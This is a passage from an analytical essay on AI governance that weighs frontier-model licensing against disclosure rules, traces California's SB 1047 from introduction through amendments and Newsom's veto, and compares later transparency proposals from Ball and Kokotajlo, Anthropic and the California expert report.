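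Supporters of licensing accepted that it would prevent the open release of dangerous models, and they cited leaks such as LLaMA's as one reason to require prior permission. High licensing thresholds exempt open models like Falcon but still reserve the most capable models for companies that keep control of them.

The critics replied that openness makes people safer. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which more than 1,800 people signed in 2023, says that public access and scrutiny make technology safer and that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation can concentrate power. It does not mention licensing. The signatories included people from Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, which had a commercial interest in open models, but also Amba Kak of AI Now and the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa. Surman told senators that researchers had used open models to develop a way of testing safety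 filters, including those of popular closed chatbots, and had revealed a possible line of attack. His example supports both sides, because outsiders found a flaw that the companies needed to know about, but an attacker could have found it the same way.

Neither side had enough evidence in 2023 to settle whether open release helps defenders more than attackers, and the answer probably depends on the danger. Software companies can often fix a flaw within days of learning about it, but no one can protect a city from a new pathogen that quickly. The critics' favorite precedent was computer security, where openness has its best record.

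### The state's veto over who may build

In Howard's view, a licensing board with the final say over who could build the most powerful technology would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world". People who wanted power would therefore try to join it or the companies it had approved. This objection differs from the worry about capture because even an honest board, independent of every company, would hold the power Howard feared.

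Howard's warning applied to a world in which AI became by far the most powerful technology in history. If AI's progress stalled, he wrote, the proposed rules would be unnecessary and might let companies capture a fairly valuable market, but society could live with that. Many supporters of licensing had the same powerful AI in mind, but disagreed with him about whether a government veto would make the world safer.

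The objection holds in full only if the board also has wide discretion and faces little review. The proposals of 2023 and 2024 were vulnerable on this point because both the Blumenthal-Hawley framework and the Center for AI Policy's bill left the standard for refusing a license largely open, though the Center's bill did allow appeals. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), administrative law and constitutional due process would constrain an American licensing agency, and the government would have to define clearly when a developer gains a legal interest in its model. These limits protect applicants against arbitrary treatment, but they offer less protection against a legislature that deliberately gives an agency broad powers, and a court may not be able to tell whether a refusal on technical grounds was really political.

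A narrow standard would help more. If the law let the agency refuse a license only when a model failed a published test, such as one for weapons assistance, officials would find it harder to punish a company for its politics. In 2023 no such test was good enough to base licensing decisions on, so Congress would have had to either give the agency discretion or make it enforce crude rules.

### The power of companies without licenses

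Advocates of regulation also argued more generally that power would concentrate anyway. Without rules, they said, a few companies would decide what to build and how much risk everyone else should bear. Howard himself supplied much of the evidence when he described how Google had more data than anyone else, made its own AI chips and ran its own data centers, and how companies with full access to good models could use them to build better ones. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise expected a few large technology companies to profit most from generative AI, even as models spread.

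Power can become concentrated without licensing, so the question is whether licensing would make it more or less concentrated. Licensing would reduce the power of the leading companies only if the agency sometimes refused to license their models. If it approved all of their models and discouraged newcomers, the companies would keep their power and gain official approval. The advocates are right that doing nothing is also risky, but it does not follow that licensing would help. A separate competition policy, or broad access to computing, might do more to disperse power.

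Most of the critics still wanted some check on the companies, but they disagreed about what it should be. Howard wanted governments to regulate risky uses of AI rather than the development of models. Surman thought regulating only uses would be a mistake, because a company that builds a product on someone else's model often cannot fix the model's flaws. He wanted binding rules for everyone, including small and open-source developers, in proportion to what they could manage. Howard remains concerned about the leading companies. In a 2026 post on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, he warns of a growing imbalance of power if the top laboratory reserves its best model for its own research.

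### Objections about whether licensing would work

Many of the same critics also argued that governments could not enforce a licensing regime. This is a separate objection, because a regime that worked as intended might still concentrate power, while one that failed to stop anyone would not.

Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that malicious developers could ignore the license requirement. Governments could monitor data centers, but as training became cheaper they would need ever more intrusive surveillance and more international cooperation. They thought licensing only the most powerful models would delay this problem by a few years at most. Howard added that people could train a model together over the internet, perhaps on the graphics chips in gaming computers. Judging by CSIS's count of models above the 10^26 threshold, developers at that scale were still few enough to police in May 2026.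 Smaller models may nevertheless have gained capabilities that would have worried regulators in 2023.

Guha and colleagues doubted that an agency could license models effectively even if developers cooperated. Regulators test cars in crashes that resemble real ones, but nobody knows all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance. Developers also update their models often, and the agency would have to decide which updates needed a new license. Licensing AI products is possible when each has a defined purpose, since the FDA had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, also concluded that simple drug-style approval would fit frontier models poorly.

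Guha and colleagues also questioned the need for licensing, noting that Wikipedia offered pointers on pandemic pathogens similar to those students had obtained from chatbots. That comparison used chatbots from 2023, so it provides little evidence about the models that companies released with extra safeguards in 2025.

The claim that licensing would concentrate power is in tension with the claim that it could not be enforced, because a license that anyone can evade excludes nobody. Both can be true if law-abiding companies comply while criminals and foreign governments do not. Licensing would then shut out honest newcomers while the most dangerous developers carried on. Drafters who respond to weak enforcement with the obvious remedy, more surveillance of chips and data centers, also strengthen the objection about power, because surveillance gives the state more of it.

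Better tests and cheaper monitoring could resolve many doubts about enforcement, but they would not address Howard's objection to the board. Someone whose only doubt was that regulators lacked good tests could reasonably oppose licensing in 2023 and support it a few years later.

### Why disclosure is less exposed

A disclosure law does not let officials keep a developer off the market, so companies have less to gain from capturing the agency that enforces it. Even developers who release their models openly can comply by publishing a report alongside the weights.

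Several critics of licensing supported disclosure from the start. On 26 June 2023, 16 days after criticizing licensing, Narayanan and Kapoor called for mandatory transparency reports from generative AI companies. Howard suggested requiring disclosure of how developers had built their models and datasets, much like nutrition labels on food, and disclosure whenever someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief, favored outside audits under government oversight and reports of harmful incidents, because they would help the government learn about risks without drastically expanding its capacity. Safety advocates could have found common ground with these critics before SB 1047 existed, but only partially, because information about a dataset is very different from a plan for preventing catastrophes.

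Disclosure costs can also weigh more heavily on small developers. If a report cost $200,000, a tenth of the hypothetical license, it would add 0.2 percent to the large developer's training bill and 20 percent to the small developer's. Guha and colleagues note that extremely expensive disclosure works like a license or a ban, because few can afford to comply. As an example, they cite the federal government's order that its agencies publish inventories of their AI uses. Large agencies complied fairly easily, but smaller ones struggled. Securities law addresses this problem by requiring less disclosure from smaller companies, and an AI law can do the same with thresholds for revenue or computing.

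A company that must prepare a long report for every release may delay an update that fixes a dangerous flaw. Published information can also help competitors coordinate. Guha and colleagues cite a study in which mandatory disclosure of gasoline prices weakened competition, particularly in lower-income areas. The comparison is loose because AI companies would be publishing safety plans, not prices, but each would learn how much caution its rivals had promised and could decide to promise no more than they had.

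## California's SB 1047 and its veto

In September 2023, the same month Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a federal license, California state senator Scott Wiener published an outline for an AI safety bill. He introduced it as SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic dangers and take precautions, but no version required a license.

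### Wiener's rejection of licensing

Wiener (2024) explained this choice in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, dated 20 May, four months before the governor vetoed the bill. He said he had personally rejected requiring a state license to release frontier models, and had also rejected automatic liability for damage and allowing members of the public to sue. He wanted the bill to be "light touch", especially for start-ups. In July he told the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper that some chief executives had asked for licensing, but that under his bill companies would "not have to get permission from an agency" (Piper, 2024).

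The veto therefore cannot explain why SB 1047 had no licensing requirement, although the need to win votes might. Wiener was also addressing engineers and investors who were angry about the bill, which gave him a reason to sound moderate. His statements are good evidence of when he left licensing out, but weaker evidence of what he would have preferred if any option could have passed.

At least two safety groups that backed SB 1047 had earlier called for stricter regulation. Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023) supported a tiered federal licensing regime like the one Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. Encode Justice, later called Encode, then campaigned for SB 1047, and Pluribus News names the Future of Life Institute as one of the bill's backers. The groups may not have changed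 their minds, since a group can want federal licensing and still support a weaker state law while Congress does nothing. The Center for AI Policy published its permit bill two months after Wiener introduced SB 1047, so some advocates in Washington were still calling for licensing when California began considering a different approach.

Prominent supporters cited the absence of a licensing requirement as an argument for the bill. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation" and noted that companies would assess their own risks without asking an agency for permission. They also cited aircraft and pharmaceuticals as technologies that government and industry had made safe. American regulators approve both before sale, so the professors might well have accepted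 stronger rules, but they did not ask for them in the letter.

### What the final bill required

The final bill covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for computing. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) would have become the developer of a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. No existing model met these conditions in August 2024, according to the podcast 80,000 Hours.

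The dollar threshold could matter more than the computing threshold. The hypothetical company with the $200 million model used 3 × 10^26 operations to train it. At the same price per operation, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $67 million and fall below the dollar threshold. As computing became cheaper, even larger runs would fall below it. Starting in 2027, a state agency would have reset the computing thresholds every year, but it could not have lowered the dollar amounts, which would have risen with inflation. The R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California Bill SB 1047* objected to an earlier version of the bill on this ground, pointing out that a competitor could train an equivalent model six months later and face no regulation.

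The bill covered only "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included damage on that scale by a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This exclusion addressed the criticism that chatbots offered little beyond what was already on Wikipedia.

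Before training a covered model, the bill required a developer to have cybersecurity protections, the ability to shut the model down, and its own written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the tests the developer would run, how those tests allowed for later modifications of the model, and when the developer would order a shutdown. It also had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it, and the developer had to publish a redacted copy.

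SB 1047 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and from using such a model internally except for training and evaluation. Without requiring a license, the bill thus addressed the danger of internal use, which was one of the arguments for licensing development.

The remaining duties were mostly about oversight:

- From 2026 an independent auditor would check the developer's compliance every year, and the developer would publish a redacted report.
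- A senior officer would sign an annual statement of compliance for the Attorney General.
- The developer would report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, to the Attorney General within 72 hours if they increased the risk of a critical harm.
- Employees could report violations without retaliation. This protection extended to contractors and unpaid advisers, and to warnings about dangerous models too small for the rest of the law.

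SB 1047 would also have imposed duties on companies that rented out very large computing clusters. The bill defined such a cluster partly by a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, enough to perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days at full speed. When a customer bought enough computing to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record who the customer was and how it paid, ask about its purpose, and be able to shut down the machines the customer was using. Microsoft had proposed in 2023 that the government license such data centers, but SB 1047 would not have required a license.

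The bill also provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, Senator Scott Wiener's office presented the cluster as a way for these groups to take part in building large AI systems. Wiener had included it from the start in response to the worry that only a few companies could afford to build such systems. The final version would have created just a consortium to plan the cluster, and only if the legislature provided the money.

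### From the February bill to the August bill

The bill changed a great deal in the legislature. The main differences concern how much power the state would have before anything went wrong.

| | Introduced, 7 February 2024 | Final, 29 August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance; no minimum cost | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million |
| State body | Frontier Model Division, whose guidance could bind developers | No division; a Board of Frontier Models approves audit rules, thresholds and advisory guidance |
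| Certification | To the division, in some cases under penalty of perjury | Signed statement to the Attorney General, with no mention of perjury |
| Standard of care | "Reasonable assurance" that the protocol would prevent critical harm | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk |
| Fines before harm | Yes | Only for an imminent risk or threat to public safety |
| Injunctions before harm | Only for an imminent risk or threat to public safety | Yes, without that limit |

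The February text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) came closer to licensing than Wiener's description suggests. Before training began, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which required reasonably ruling out that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, even after others modified it. The developer might show, for instance, that the model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model already found safe. It would then certify its reasons to the Frontier Model Division and be exempt from most of the other duties.

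A developer that could not make this determination could still have trained the model, but not while an unreasonable risk remained. It would also have had to "implement all covered guidance", including the division's own. The division could not have rejected a certification, so developers would not have needed its permission. But it could have written binding conditions for the models that looked most dangerous, which would have given it much of a licensing agency's influence. It would also have charged fees, accredited outside certifiers, and appointed a committee to advise the governor on when to declare an AI emergency.

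The final bill only required developers to consider the state's guidance, and it dropped the ban on starting a risky training run. It also replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care, the usual standard in negligence law. Reasonable care was easier to meet because it depends on what the developer did, not on how confident anyone can be about the result. With the tests available in 2024, a developer could have followed the best current practice and still been unable to offer much assurance.

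Amendments to SB 1047 narrowed the Attorney General's power to seek fines but widened the power to seek injunctions. Under the February version, the state could seek fines for any violation, but courts could grant injunctions only in response to harm or an imminent threat. (A separate clause let courts order a shutdown as "other relief" without repeating this limit.) In May, Wiener assured the AI community that the Attorney General could stop a release only by proving an imminent threat. The final bill dropped that requirement, so the state could have blocked a model's release before anyone was hurt if a judge agreed that the model posed an unreasonable risk.

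### Anthropic's letters

Many of these changes followed a letter that Anthropic (2024) sent to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July. Anthropic said it would support the bill if the legislature amended it substantially. It agreed that companies lacked sufficient incentives to manage catastrophic risk, but it did not want the state to decide in advance how they should do so. Its own safety policy was less than a year old, and applying it to a first product launch had revealed many ambiguities. Anthropic argued that a state agency that had never built frontier models could easily require the wrong precautions.

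Anthropic proposed relying on deterrence. Each company would decide what went into its protocol and publish it. Before any harm, the state could act only against a company that failed to write, publish or follow its protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a company would share liability if its protocol fell short of best practices in a way that contributed to it.

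This would avoid rigid rules, but liability does little to deter a company that thinks the disaster will never happen, and if the company is wrong, other people will suffer too. Anthropic partly acknowledged this gap, writing that skeptics could choose not to guard against risks they did not believe in, at their own peril. The Nation (2024) reported that Wiener liked most of Anthropic's suggestions but was reluctant to give up enforcement before harm occurs.

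The legislature fully or largely met several of Anthropic's requests. It removed the Frontier Model Division, the references to perjury, and the mention of deleting a model's weights as a remedy. It also made the quality of a protocol relevant to whether a developer had taken reasonable care. Developers would publish redacted protocols instead of filing them with the division, but they would also have to send the Attorney General a redacted copy and show the full version on request. The legislature accepted a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, but not the proposal to use 10 percent of the original model's cost where that was higher. It only partly met the central request, which concerned enforcement before harm, because it restricted fines but not injunctions.

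Anthropic failed to remove the customer checks for computing providers or the whistleblower protection for contractors. The legislature also kept a catch-all clause in the definition of critical harm and refused to extend the deadline for incident reports from 72 hours to 15 days. SB 53 later adopted the 15-day deadline.

The removal of the division is the best evidence that the bill's backers responded to concerns about concentrated power. Anthropic had written that many people reasonably feared an agency with "very wide latitude", which might harm start-ups and independent developers depending on its political agenda. Howard had objected to a licensing board on similar grounds. But the legislature also deleted, at Anthropic's request, a section that required AI companies and computing providers to publish uniform prices and forbade them to discriminate among customers. Wiener had included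 it to promote competition. Anthropic correctly considered it unrelated to catastrophic risk, but anyone worried about the power of AI companies had reason to keep it.

On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and what it had asked for. Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but it was not certain. It still worried about the injunctions and the audits. An auditor checking compliance with every requirement would also have to consider whether the developer had taken reasonable care, so the audit could become a judgment of whether the precautions were adequate.

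Anthropic also told Newsom that transparency alone was not enough, because a company could publish a very weak plan and risk only public disapproval. It wanted stronger incentives, perhaps through liability or insurance, and thought prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years. A year later, when it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic complained of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. This is hard to reconcile with its August 2024 letter, which said companies would decide the details of their protocols themselves.

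### Small firms and open models

The state Senate passed an early version of the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly passed the final version by 48 to 16, according to Aaronson's *In Support of SB 1047*. Piper cited one poll in which 77 percent of Californians favored the bill. Supporters included national security figures such as the retired general Jack Shanahan, who had run the Pentagon's AI center.

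Most of the organized opposition came from the technology industry. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and create arbitrary obstacles in a competitive industry. The start-up incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders warned that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech", as quoted in Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024). The same article lists the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li among the opponents.

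The founders' fears had some basis in the February text, which set no minimum training cost. It covered any model that performed about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, and a small company might have been able to build such a model cheaply a few years later. Wiener conceded in May that critics had raised good-faith concerns about burdens on smaller developers, and by July the bill had a training-cost threshold of $100 million. After that, the claim that SB 1047 would directly regulate ordinary start-ups was wrong.

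Start-ups could still suffer indirectly. Many built products on models that Meta let anyone download, and they feared that the threat of liability would make Meta stop releasing them. Wiener told Piper he had made two amendments for open-source developers. They no longer had to be able to shut down copies outside their possession, and they were no longer liable for models that someone else had changed significantly.

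These amendments did not solve the deeper problem Howard had raised about open models. A developer's tests still had to account for later modifications, and the bill counted removing safeguards as a modification. Publishing the weights of a model that was dangerous without its safeguards would therefore probably have created an unreasonable risk. The most capable models would have been the most likely to stay closed, as under a licensing regime.

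Mozilla (2024) praised Wiener's willingness to talk, but on 8 August it joined Hugging Face and the open-source research group EleutherAI in sending a letter of concern to the legislature and the governor. The R Street coalition conceded that the bill would not ban any existing open model but predicted that open models would gradually be phased out. On 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the flexibility that amendments had added but still found substantial problems in the bill's underlying design.

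OpenAI (2024) also opposed the bill, in a letter dated the same day as Anthropic's cautious approval, and stressed its support for federal regulation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested federal licensing 15 months earlier. A company can consistently want one national rule and no state rules, but Congress was not close to passing such a rule, and in practice OpenAI was opposing a much weaker requirement than the one Altman had suggested. Senator Scott Wiener's office responded that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision of the bill (*Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, 2024).

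### The veto message

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) objects mainly to how the bill decided which models to regulate. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, but Newsom argued that smaller, specialized models might prove equally or even more dangerous. He wrote that the bill could therefore give the public "a false sense of security about controlling this fast-moving technology".

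Newsom also complained that the bill applied regardless of whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large model. Regulating AI by its use is reasonable for a system that screens job applicants, but it fits SB 1047 less well, because a company may sell a model for harmless office work and a terrorist may use the same model to plan an attack. The bill's duties applied to the model as a whole because its developer could not know all its uses in advance.

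Newsom did not raise the concentration objection, which was that the bill would entrench large companies, shut out open models or give officials too much control over who could build AI. His first complaint even conflicts with that objection, since a law that covered smaller models would impose costs on smaller developers. He mentioned the Board of Frontier Models without criticizing it, but he exaggerated its role by describing it as a body to oversee the development of these models. The board would have approved thresholds, audit rules and guidance, and would have had no authority over any particular model.

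Newsom worried about holding back innovation, and he began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Some opponents of the bill had lobbied him out of concern for growth, and others out of concern about the concentration of power. He did not give concentration as his reason in the message, but it may still have influenced him.

Newsom still supported safety regulation. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", and called for clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors. He was willing to let California act alone if Congress did nothing. But he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do and how their abilities were developing, and he thought SB 1047 lacked that basis.

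Newsom's veto message gave the bill's supporters little guidance about what to cut. He did not object to the audits, the whistleblower protection or the 72-hour deadline, and he did not discuss reasonable care or the Attorney General's injunctions. Zvi observed in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the safeguards Newsom described mostly amounted to having a safety policy, publishing it and following it. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, kept those duties. It also kept the two features he had criticized most, the threshold of 10^26 operations and the coverage of models regardless of where people used them. It dropped the duty of care and the ban on unreasonably risky releases, which he had hardly discussed.

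The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action called the veto a setback and said that supporters would keep working on AI safety legislation (*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024). On the same day, Newsom announced that he had enlisted leading AI experts to help the state (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). The experts' report recommended transparency the following June.

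## The case for disclosure first, October 2024 to July 2025

Sixteen days after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had disagreed about the bill, published a joint proposal in TIME, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). Ball was a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center who had criticized the bill, and Kokotajlo was a former OpenAI researcher who feared an AI catastrophe. They wrote that they still disagreed about SB 1047, but neither knew how capable AI would become, and both thought the public knew too little to decide whether to regulate it. They recommended transparency because it had fewer downsides than other regulation and was more likely to win wide support, but they did not say which reason mattered more.

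Over the next nine months, two papers from Anthropic and the report by Newsom's experts also focused on transparency. The three differed considerably in what information would be made public and in their other recommendations.

### What each text would disclose

Ball and Kokotajlo wanted disclosure to begin while a model was still in development. When a company first observed a major new capability, it would tell the public about the capability but not how it was achieved. The federal AI Safety Institute could pass on the news without naming the company. Companies would also publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow, and their "safety cases", which explain why a model will behave as intended or at least will not cause a catastrophe. Companies could redact sensitive parts of the safety cases and would not need a regulator to approve them.

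The proposal was partly about power. Ball and Kokotajlo warned that companies could build world-changing systems known only to their own staff and perhaps a few senior officials. Disclosure would reduce the power that comes from such secrecy. Howard had feared the power of a licensing board, but disclosure would not give any official a veto.

Their fourth measure was whistleblower protection, with the final text of SB 1047 as a starting point. *Frontier AI Regulation* had listed such protection in 2023, but the demand in its later form came from company employees. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees, 11 of them from OpenAI, signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone but their employers. Ordinary whistleblower law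 did not solve this because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal.

The letter asked companies, not legislators, to make four commitments: not to enforce agreements that banned criticism over risks; to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body; to support open criticism; and not to retaliate against anyone who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed.

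Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, also from October 2024, focused on safety plans. Companies would publish the capability thresholds at which they would add safeguards, along with risk evaluations for each new generation of models. Anthropic had followed such a plan since September 2023 and called it a prototype for regulation. It also wanted a way to verify what companies published but did not specify one.

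Anthropic did not think disclosure was enough, as it had already told Newsom. To prevent weak plans, it suggested that regulators could name the dangers plans must address, or even set the standards they must meet. It wanted governments to act within 18 months. Anthropic was proposing disclosure and pressure on weak plans at the same time, rather than disclosure first.

Newsom's experts published their final report on 17 June 2025. The group was led by Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) did not endorse any bill, but it covered more ground than the other texts. The experts wanted more openness about training data, safety practices, cybersecurity, testing before release and how people use models after release. Most of this information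 would go to the public, because journalists, academics and civic groups are often the first to notice harm. The government or an approved auditor could receive the more sensitive details. CDT (2025), a digital-rights group, praised the draft report's focus on transparency, so the idea appealed to people well outside the safety movement.

In July 2025, Anthropic asked for less in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) than it had wanted nine months earlier. Under its two-page *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, a company would publish its safety framework, a "system card" summarizing its tests and safeguards for each new model, and a statement that it had complied with the framework. An attorney general could seek penalties for material violations, but the company would have 30 days to correct them. Verification now meant that the company certified its own compliance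 and was banned from lying about it. Anthropic presented the proposal as an interim step while others developed safety standards, a process that might take years.

CSIS counted this framework among the lightest of the nine it compared and was surprised that it contained no security measures. The framework's definition of catastrophic risk also omits cyberattacks by people using a model, although Anthropic had warned about them in October.

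| | Ball and Kokotajlo, 2024 | Anthropic, 2024 | California report, 2025 | Anthropic, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What companies would publish | New capabilities, training goals, safety cases | Safety plans, risk evaluations | Data sources, safety and security practices, test results, patterns of use | Safety frameworks, system cards, compliance statements |
| Outside checks | Feedback from scientists and the public | Wanted, but not specified | Independent evaluators with legal protection | None |
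| Incident reports | No | No | Yes | No |
| Whistleblowers | Protection based on SB 1047 | Not mentioned | Protection, possibly for reports of legal but risky conduct | Existing law, triggered by the ban on false statements |
| Liability for harm | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No recommendation | Not mentioned |

These differences would have affected the hypothetical company whose model can coach a novice through parts of making a pathogen. Under Ball and Kokotajlo's proposal, it would have had to announce this ability when its testers first noticed it, perhaps months before release. Under Anthropic's 2025 framework, it could have withheld the test results until release, or indefinitely if it only used the model internally. Protections like those in SB 1047 would have covered a tester who warned the authorities that the safeguards seemed too weak. Anthropic's framework would have given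 the tester clear legal protection only if the company had lied about its compliance.

Anthropic wanted to exempt small developers and suggested cutoffs of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. This partly answers the charge in Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* that the regulation Anthropic's chief executive wanted would protect the company from competition. Bommasani and colleagues cautioned against basing coverage on company size, because small companies can build influential and risky models, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as their example.

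### Why disclosure would come before standards

The argument starts from how little outsiders know about what AI developers do. Bommasani and colleagues cite an index that scored 14 major developers on openness in 2024. The developers averaged 31 percent for disclosing how they reduced risks and 15 percent for disclosing the effects of their models after release. A legislator writing a safety standard would have had to guess what the companies were already doing and whether it worked.

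The companies did not have settled methods for evaluating models either. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that such methods go out of date within months. If a legislature had written a particular test into law, companies might soon have been required to run a useless test.

A disclosure law can avoid this problem because legislators can make a company publish its test results without knowing which test is right. Outsiders can then compare companies, find gaps and learn which precautions work. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) had similarly argued that safety reports would help developers manage risks and policymakers design better-targeted rules.

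The last step is to use the evidence to decide whether stronger rules are needed. People who disagreed about the danger could all accept this, since each side could expect the evidence to prove it right. Kokotajlo could support disclosure as a warning system, and a skeptic could support it to show that heavier regulation was unnecessary.

The California report provides some evidence that disclosure can change minds. The final version added new findings about risk to the draft published in March 2025, many of them from the companies' own publications. Anthropic had put extra safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI had written that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. The report concluded that the evidence for such risks had grown in only three months.

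These companies had disclosed their findings voluntarily, so they could also withhold them. According to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety results, and OpenAI never released a system card for GPT-4.1. Anthropic argued that a legal duty to disclose would stop companies from withdrawing their disclosures as models became more powerful, when the information would matter most.

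### "Trust but verify"

Bommasani and colleagues called their approach "trust but verify." They argued that policy should draw on what developers report, since developers know the most about their models, but that others must be able to check it. They took this lesson partly from the tobacco industry, which paid for public statements stressing uncertainty while its own research confirmed that smoking was harmful. They also cited ExxonMobil, whose researchers modeled global warming accurately while the company publicly called such projections speculative. They did not accuse AI companies of similar deceit.

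Third-party evaluation would be one check. Thousands of independent researchers with no commercial ties to the developers are willing to test models, but many companies' terms of service prohibit safety research, so researchers risk losing access or being sued. The report favored a "safe harbor", a legal protection for researchers acting in good faith, which more than 350 researchers and advocates had requested in March 2024. A third-party audit would still be needed to check whether a company secured its weights or followed its safety framework internally, because outside researchers can only test what a released model will do. The report praised auditing in general terms without saying whether the law should require it.

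Incident reporting would cover what tests miss. Developers would have to report certain harmful events, and users could report them voluntarily, as with cybersecurity incidents. The experts recommended starting with a short list of harms so that important reports would not get lost among trivial ones. Reports could go confidentially to agencies that already have the power to act on them. But the experts acknowledged that compliance can be low even when reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. Agencies also need staff to read the reports. One federal estimate put the ten-year cost of a reporting system for cyber incidents in the billions of dollars.

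Whistleblowers could reveal what a company had hidden from evaluators and the government. The report recognized the problem described in the employees' letter, noting that a company might release a model in violation of its own safety policy without breaking any law. It suggested that legislators consider protecting people who report risks in good faith, even if the conduct is legal. It also discussed protecting contractors, but noted that this would cost companies more.

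The report did not recommend when developers should have to pay for harm, a question that had been central to SB 1047. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* pointed out that the report lacked any serious discussion of liability. The experts mentioned lawsuits mainly as something companies could avoid by being open and following good practice. In their account of the tobacco industry, however, lawsuits finally brought the hidden evidence to light. They were right that this happened too late for many smokers, but they proposed no other way to make a company pay if it published a bad safety plan, followed it faithfully and caused a disaster.

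### Reading, checking and acting on disclosures

Disclosure reduces risk only if someone can understand the information, check it and do something about it. Each of these was difficult in 2025.

Published test results can be hard to interpret. Transformer quotes an independent analyst who could not tell from OpenAI's tests whether its o1-preview model met the company's own definition of high risk, and who doubted that OpenAI could tell either. Companies also choose their own tests and thresholds, which makes their results hard to compare. Even Ball and Kokotajlo would have let each company's safety plan determine which new capabilities were important enough to announce. Legislators could require all companies to report results in the same way, but to write that requirement they would need some of the knowledge that disclosure is supposed to give them.

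Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy complained to Transformer that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". Outside evaluators help, but those with special access depend on the companies' cooperation. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how evaluators such as METR must justify in advance every piece of information they want to make public. The California report proposed that companies disclose how much time and access evaluators had, whether they were paid, and whether they were free to publish bad results. Readers could then judge how much to trust a favorable evaluation.

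The case for disclosure is weakest on how people would act on the information. Suppose the hypothetical company published an honest system card showing that its testers disagreed about its safeguards. Journalists could criticize it and customers could leave, but Anthropic's 2025 proposal would not have let any official stop the release if the company had followed its own framework. Bommasani and colleagues noted that some scholars call this kind of problem "transparency washing", the pursuit of openness that changes nothing. They suggested that governments plan in advance how to use disclosed information in future decisions. None of the four texts included such a plan, named a test result that should lead to stricter rules, or set a date for deciding whether disclosure had been enough.

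The report's success stories also involve more than disclosure. It praises building codes, which it calls extremely prescriptive, as well as pesticide regulation and mandatory seat belts. These rules drew on experience and research, which supports collecting evidence first, but they worked because governments eventually told companies what to do. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, but the federal government did not require belts in all new cars until 1968. The experts conceded that society has only a fraction of that time to regulate AI.

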